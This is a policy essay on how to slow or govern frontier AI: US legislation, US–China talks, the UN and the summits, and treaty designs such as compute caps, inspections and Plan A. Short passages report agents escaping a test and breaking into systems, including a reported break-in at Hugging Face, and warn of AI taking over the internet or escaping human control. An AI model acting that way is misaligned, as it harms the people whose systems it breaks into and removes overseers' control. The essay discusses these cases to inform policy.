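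None of these authorities has clear power to set the pace for every frontier developer. Most can act against a single company over a particular product or breach. That may be enough to stop something obviously dangerous, but not to slow a group of companies that each obey the law and together move too fast.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to fill part of this gap. On November 30, in the same essay that announced Anthropic's voluntary steps, Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier developers with five principles:

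1. risk assessment requirements
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI

The risk assessments, tests and evaluators would mainly give the government and the public better information. The speed limits would do more to restrict companies. Amodei suggested that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, which none of the authorities in the table can clearly do now.

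The law would apply to all American frontier developers, so no company would fall behind a domestic rival by waiting. That removes the strongest objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait, which binds only Anthropic, but Chinese developers still might not wait. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 126 days in total.

A lot would depend on how "much stronger" was defined. A company could avoid the wait by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Congress could close that loophole by requiring that every new model be compared with the last one that completed a full wait. Inspectors would also need to know what the company's researchers were using every day, which an embedded evaluator could find out.

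Amodei thinks pausing AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because careful developers can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Under his proposed law, Anthropic would not be the only judge of whether AI can be built safely.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", repeating his accusation from September. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this problem in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation themselves. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

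The suspicion is reasonable, since the law would require practices that Anthropic has already adopted and a newcomer might struggle to afford. Companies can also benefit from drafting some parts of a law more carefully than others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework for federal law describes *preemption*, the replacement of state laws by federal law, in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which the rest depends. If Congress passed such a law before anyone had worked out those details, companies could escape the state laws immediately and wait years for the federal rules meant to replace them.

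The charge of regulatory capture fits Amodei's plan less well on this point, because the plan would leave companies open to lawsuits and keep most state laws in place. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for protection from both. Congress could also protect newcomers by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold. A newcomer that grew large enough to challenge the leaders would lose that exemption, but by then it could probably afford the evaluators.

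Sacks's own preference is also open to the charge that the companies will write the rules. Under the accord he praised, the leading companies meet to set their own standards, and no public official has to approve them. If that is a danger, it is greater there than under a law that Congress debates in public and an independent agency enforces.

Lawmakers can reduce the danger without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. Americans for Responsible Innovation says developers should advise on safety standards but the government must set and enforce them. It wants government examiners to check compliance until a trustworthy market of private auditors exists, and it would let federal law replace state law only within narrow limits. Its fuller proposal adds an emergency power for threats that existing standards do not cover. The government could use this power to do what the Commerce Department did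 in June, but it would have to justify its action in a prompt court review.

### Congress

In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation observed that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Congress had several proposals to consider by then:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a House bill from 2025, would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.
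- A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models.
- The White House (2026) had published its own National Policy Framework for AI in March, as a set of recommendations to Congress.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a plan for a federal law.

The Senate Commerce Committee also planned to consider frontier AI legislation that summer.

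Preemption divides people who otherwise agree that Congress should act. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported California's law early but would prefer a consistent national approach, while OpenAI and Meta gave the law milder support and warned that different rules in each state could hamper innovation. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal law, developers would face fewer obligations than they do now.

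On September 30, the day after the White House signing, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for those who make or misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. It would also help with the problem of intent in existing hacking law if prosecutors could charge a company for failing to control an agent.

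*Newsweek* reported around the same time that competition with China had produced an unusually broad consensus in Congress on AI legislation. By early December, Congress had not passed a law for frontier developers. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

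## Agreements between governments

Any law that Congress passes will apply only in the United States, and many opponents of slowing down start their argument from that limit. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he ruled out a pause because China would not pause. He added that if China won, there would be "no day after tomorrow", as *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments accept it, neither will slow down.

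### Testing the argument

Bessent's conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. China is close enough to overtake the United States if American developers slow down.
2. China will continue at full speed whatever the United States does.
3. Falling behind China would be worse than the dangers of racing.
4. The only alternative to racing is to slow down alone.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A year-long American halt would therefore probably give up the lead, while a two-month delay probably would not. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test. If AI is now speeding up its own development, a lead of a few months may matter more than it used to.

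The United States can influence the gap by restricting sales of advanced chips. It tightened its restrictions on November 16, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The restrictions will matter less as China makes more of its own chips. In May, Trump said China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

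It is harder to say whether China would slow down. In some ways it already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of this protects the Communist Party's control of information, and a chatbot could pass while being dangerous in other ways. A voluntary government framework, revised in September 2025, warns about people losing control of advanced AI. But these rules do not limit how fast a company may build more capable models, and the government has set ambitious targets for spreading AI through the economy. The rules suggest that Beijing could make its developers slow down, but they are weaker evidence that it wants to.

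Chinese officials have spoken in favour of safety without offering to slow down. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, which makes safety sound like a way to go faster. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for its AI talks with the United States.

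Bessent may be right about China, but his government has not publicly tested this by offering to slow down if China does. The talks that followed his remark include no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Beijing can also cite a refusal from Trump, who said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulations meant to control AI and "won't allow that," BigGo Finance reports.

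Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies a very low payoff for falling behind. Suppose two countries play the earlier assurance game, but a country that paces while its rival races gets −8 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing brings 3*p* − 8(1 − *p*) on average and racing brings 1 + *p*, so pacing is better only when *p* is above 0.9, instead of one half. A country with so much to lose needs very good evidence that its rival is pacing, which is a reason to work on inspection rather than give up on an agreement. The claim also leaves out the possibility that both countries lose control of their AI, in which case it would hardly matter who had been ahead.

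Governments also have options besides racing and stopping unilaterally. Bessent was rejecting a pause, but the July petition and Amodei's September plan called for a slower pace, ideally in both countries at once. Martin considers an indefinite pause impractical if somebody will eventually build whatever can be built, but thinks pacing might slow development enough to get safeguards in place. Eight days after his remark, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026).

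Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. The controls help protect the lead that would give American developers time for safety work, and Washington could offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that a slowdown is one more attempt to hold their country back.

### The incident channel

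In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials but kept chip controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

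Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the AI discussion as part of a round of trade talks, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue in that format, though officials from the two countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

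Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh item establishes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and commits both countries to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same text, but with "super intelligence" in place of AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, though the Chinese text does not contain it.

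The agreement requires the two governments to do little more than set up a channel. It does not define an incident, require either side to report one, or require the other to answer. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also began as just a means of communication, in 1963. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have not yet accepted such a duty for AI. Having a line also does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined the Pentagon's request for a call.

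On November 10, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The choice of staff is not obvious, because responsibility for AI is unclear in both countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or negotiations with China about AI risks.

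The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 added little detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

A working channel between governments could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them and retaliate. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened and how to block the agents. But they would first have to know about the break-in, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Chinese officials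 would also have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack might also call it an accident.

Regular use of a communication channel might make an explanation sent through it more believable. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends exchanging technical information outside emergencies, so that the people at each end know one another and the channel works when they need it. Use of the channel would be voluntary, and the two governments would use other routes for clearly hostile acts by either state. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

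The channel would do little to slow the race, because reports of accidents do not show how fast each country is advancing. The dialogue might do more, since Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two countries can end up racing because one thinks the danger is lower than the other does. If American and Chinese officials trusted the same tests, they might at least agree on how dangerous a model was. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to also discuss what to do about humans losing control of the most advanced models. Each side might still hold back its best tests, because a test of a model's hacking ability can also show how to improve that ability.

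### Informing, consulting and deciding

Other international efforts include many more countries. A body can *inform* governments by collecting evidence or passing on warnings, and *consult* them by bringing them together to talk. It *decides* only if it can set a rule that states or developers must follow. The table applies these distinctions to the two American-Chinese arrangements and the wider ones.

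| Body or agreement | Informs | Consults | Decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Yes, if a government chooses to report | No | No | The two governments, but only to set it up |
| US–China AI dialogue | Yes, by exchanging testing methods | Yes | No | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, by presenting the panel's findings | Yes | No | Nobody |
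| AI summits | Yes, through an expert report | Yes | No, though they collect promises | Nobody legally |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Yes, if members disclose risks | Yes | Only if members turn it into law | Nobody yet |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

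The panel relies on existing research and cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model or its internal records. Developers also release new models every few months, so parts of an annual report may soon be out of date. The panel may be most useful to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves and do not want to rely on American or Chinese assessments. Better evidence would not oblige any of them to act, just as decades of UN climate reports have not obliged governments to act on climate change.

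The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the participants cannot impose rules. Countries without frontier developers also share the risks, and the Dialogue at least lets them speak. Neither UN body covers military AI, although governments fear losing the race partly for military reasons.

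### The summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The two leading rivals in AI, the United States and China, joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It did not require anyone to slow down. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence.

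The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a rule about stopping. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. On paper, this committed rivals from the United States and China to the same kind of restraint at the same time.

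However, each company set its own levels, and the summit created no body to check them or penalise a breach. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its stronger promise to pause. People could argue about whether this was consistent with what it had signed in Seoul, but no summit official had the authority to decide.

Later summits moved away from restraint. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which placed more emphasis on AI's benefits and on sharing them widely. A broad declaration can attract almost all governments because it commits them to so little. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Each host has a large influence on the agenda, so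 work begun at one summit may not continue at the next.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to use a different forum, the G20 group of major economies. On November 30, 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for good.

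The G20 is small enough for serious negotiation and includes the United States, China and the European Union, so its members have legal authority over nearly all frontier developers. But its leaders work by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Their declarations are also not legally binding, so a developer would have to obey the compact only if its own government passed a law requiring it or made compliance a condition of something the developer needed.

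Governments have agreed to limit a similar race over corporate taxes, in which countries competed to offer lower rates. In 2021, G20 leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies, and many countries then wrote it into law. In January 2025, after returning to office, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. An agreement on AI could likewise lead to real rules, but a country could abandon it after an election.

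Burnham might get agreement on the principle of human control fairly easily. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, and Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Both governments could therefore sign a statement supporting it without changing what their developers do. Independent checks would be a better test of the compact. The companies that signed the White House Accord have already accepted outside auditors in principle, but an international version would need common standards and some way for one country to trust another's auditors. China might see foreign inspectors as spies, and the United States might see inspections as the global regulation that Trump said he would not allow.

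Britain has not yet adopted a comparable law. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Britain could pass a law covering the developers within its jurisdiction, including London-based Google DeepMind, and give other countries a working example. Waiting avoids a conflict with the eventual compact, but it makes British action depend on other governments, which may never agree.

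Negotiations on the compact will run through 2027, and any country that wanted to make it binding would then have to pass its own law. If Amodei's September warning was right, AI agents could take over the internet before the compact is in place.

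## Proposals for an international agency or joint project

The summits, the UN bodies and the incident channel let governments talk about AI, but none of them can stop a training run. Several writers have designed arrangements that could. Some want an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to cap or license large training runs. Others want countries to build the most advanced AI together. Still others would rely on each side's ability to disable the other's computers.

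### An agency that caps training runs

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), so a limit on AI development can be a single number. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a limit, with principles taken from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre outlines an agency in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up a body like the IAEA. Whoever controls large amounts of computing power would report its use to their own government and to the agency, partly through hardware that reports automatically. The agency and its member countries would agree on limits on computing power, and the countries would write those limits into law.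 The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved. Countries that stayed out would find it hard to buy advanced chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades.

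An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto those changes. In an emergency, the head of this body could change the limits alone for 30 days. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

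| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |

The treaty's training limits are very strict. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not retrain them heavily.

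A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The Council could also call for sanctions or make a violator give up its chips. But an inspection would need the consent of every Council member, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model here, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

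The draft deals with this weakness by allowing "protective actions". A country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the computers involved. It would have to try other means first if there was time, and publicly explain what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if condemning it required consensus, an attacker with a seat could block that too. In the worst case, the decision would pass from the agency to whichever country was prepared to use force.

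### What inspectors can count

Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that experts often use as a unit of computing power, needs roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find clusters of about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be very difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

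Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could restrict those connections. They could also measure power use, or rerun some of the work an operator had declared and compare the results. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because a model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

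In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Research now could make later inspections cheaper and reduce the risk that they expose secrets.

The MIRI draft requires inspection of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A banned run would therefore be impractical on a cluster just small enough to escape inspection.

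That protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that initially needs 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years of progress | Computing needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |

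An agency could lower its cap every year, as Aguirre suggests, but it would then have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues would rather ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers could report banned research that the inspectors miss.

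The ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because an important new method might fit on a few pages and a small group could develop it on ordinary computers. The ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish. There is a precedent in American law, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional.

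The draft also assumes that AI cannot do much to speed up AI research. That was reasonable in August 2025, but a year later Amodei wrote that AI was accelerating its own development. Scher and colleagues warned that once such systems exist, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. A treaty signed now would therefore need more intrusive inspections than the draft proposes.

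### Building the most advanced AI together

In a joint project, developers would share a single model instead of remaining rivals, as they would under an agency. Scher and colleagues cite, among other alternatives, a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its member countries would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

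People often call a joint international AI project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Each member of CERN has one vote on its council, however much it pays, and a simple majority decides most questions. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Those rules suit particle physics, but an AI project that published a dangerous model would make it available to everyone. The United States and China would also be unlikely to accept the same voting power as a country with no AI industry.

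Intelsat, an organisation that mostly Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, had rules that might suit them better. Votes depended on investment, and the American member, the company Comsat, began with about 61 percent. Important decisions needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 percent, so Comsat could block a decision but not make one alone. Under new rules in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. This arrangement gave the country with the best technology a reason to join, and the others could expect more influence later. But the Soviet Union stayed out and started a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

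CERN did not stop Americans from building their own accelerators, and Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from launching satellites. A joint AI project would likewise be one more competitor unless it came with a ban on other projects. A project with such a ban would need all the inspections in the MIRI draft as well as a laboratory.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that race only because neither trusts the other could use a joint project to share all their profits, advance together and choose the safer pace. When the hazard is low, however, racing would still bring them more profit, so the project would also need members who cared about losses to the rest of the world.

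Aguirre doubts that any joint project could be safe from attack. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that no existing institution could house AI this powerful without inviting one. An uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone, and a controlled one would threaten the adversaries of whoever controlled it. Including those adversaries as members would help. The project could also require approval from several countries to run the model, but the country where the computers stood could still seize them by force.

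### Restraint under threat

Some strategists think rivals might hold back even without a common institution, because each could wreck the other's project. This theory, proposed in 2025, is known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could hack its training run or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. Each government would decide for itself when to attack, without a vote. Supporters suggest reducing the danger by agreeing in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

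The AI Futures Project combined a similar threat with a negotiated agreement. Its scenario, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces as a recommendation and not a prediction, has the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040. "Plan A", as the authors call it, would work roughly as follows:

1. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily pause new training runs while they negotiate.
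2. They move nearly all their AI chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can watch the other's work.
3. Companies publish how they train their models, and both countries raise a common ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to study alignment.
5. They allow superintelligence only once they are confident of controlling it.

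Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by someone who helped to write the scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Kokotajlo, the project's leader, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Under the plan, if the deal collapsed, each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal was made. Kokotajlo explained that the world would have ten or even a hundred times more computing power after some years, so a race that resumed then with those data centres intact would be far faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

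Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all the countries would check that the others were doing so. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and eventually both countries ban it.

A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is a bad way to settle disputes between countries that can ruin each other's economies. It argues that an agreement normally narrows what the parties can fight about. Radar can detect a missile launch, it adds, but judging whether an AI project has become dangerous may depend on experts who disagree. It also warns that a country that relied less on AI than its rival might destroy everyone's computers to gain an advantage. One of the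 scenario's authors replied that they had left the rules loose on purpose, would welcome better ones, and thought that even bargaining with full information would improve on the present race.

That may be true of the information, but the threat needs better rules. If the only penalty is destroying much of the economy, a government may ignore small breaches until it faces a large one. The two countries could agree on smaller penalties, such as shutting down one data centre for a month, and appoint a joint panel to establish the facts before any penalty is imposed.

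Plan A's own proponents consider it risky. Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and the chance of total catastrophe if it does at about 15 percent. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives one author's estimates of a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 and a 50 percent chance that the deal would break down or badly weaken by then.

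*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* favors a moving ceiling over a long halt, mainly because it expects a permanent pause to collapse within years or decades. It adds that a long halt would give any secret project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how long alignment will take, and that AI capable of automating research is already too dangerous to build. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether expert-level AI would help people solve alignment or whether people would lose control once it was built.

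### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once already to put a dangerous new technology under international control before a race was fully under way. The UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, produced in March 1946 by a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspections alone would fail. Plants that make reactor fuel can also help to make bombs, so inspectors would always have to guess at each country's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any plant of this kind run by a country would then be a warning, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries,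 so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the authority and added penalties. On June 14, 1946, he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", and proposed these terms:

- The authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and license and inspect the rest.
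- Any country that made a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants would face swift and certain punishment.
- The permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator.
- Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The Soviet government objected that Baruch's plan would leave the Americans with the only bombs until the control system was complete. It also expected America's friends to have a majority in the authority, which would own part of Soviet industry and send foreigners into a closed country. Without the veto, the same majority could vote to punish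 the Soviet Union. On July 1, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

The commission endorsed the main American terms at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have succeeded. Baruch's insistence that no country could veto penalties for violations made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his scientists started their first reactor on December 25, 1946, days before the commission's vote. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step: the Americans wanted inspections before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet government wanted disarmament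 to come first.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would register their chip clusters within the same 120 days, and both would have a veto. These terms address two of the main Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan, but the veto would let either country block its own punishment for a violation, which Baruch sought to prevent.

Unlike Baruch's plan, Plan A offers the country that is behind a chance to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to contain China. Even good inspections cannot settle this dispute over terms, because they show only whether the two countries are keeping an agreement.

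A joint project most resembles the authority that Oppenheimer and his colleagues imagined, but their safeguard of spreading plants among countries would be weaker for AI. The safeguard relied on the time a government would need to make a bomb after seizing a uranium plant, during which other countries could respond. A government that seized a finished model could copy it and start using it the same day.

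### What the nuclear agency can and cannot do

Countries accepted a much weaker institution in 1957, when the IAEA began work. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its board now has 35 members, none with a veto. Most of its inspections are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under that treaty, five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspection.

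The IAEA is good at accounting for material that countries have declared. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It also checked South Africa's account of the six bombs it had built and dismantled. But it has no power to license a reactor or cap a country's supply of uranium. An agency that could forbid a training run would be much closer to the authority Baruch proposed than to the IAEA.

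The International Atomic Energy Agency has found it much harder to detect undeclared nuclear activity than to monitor declared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on a bomb partly at a site that the agency's inspectors visited regularly. The agency has since gained wider access in countries that agree to it. It did detect cheating in North Korea, where its samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium in 1992. North Korea refused a special inspection the following year. The agency's board reported this to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

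Enforcement ultimately depended on the great powers, as it would under each of the AI designs. AI inspectors would also have a harder job in one respect, because the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Physics sets a rough minimum for the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, so the agency's measurements don't go out of date.

The agency's other advantage was that it could offer help with civilian nuclear power to countries that accepted inspection. The MIRI draft copies this incentive by letting members buy and use AI chips while denying them to non-members, which may persuade more countries to join than a treaty of prohibitions alone would.

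### Too much power in one place

An institution strong enough to stop anyone from building powerful AI could misuse its power. Under the MIRI draft, officials would know the location of almost every large group of chips and what leading researchers were working on. The American and Chinese governments would receive all of this, and China's rulers do not face competitive elections. A government could use the same powers to silence critics or cripple a foreign company.

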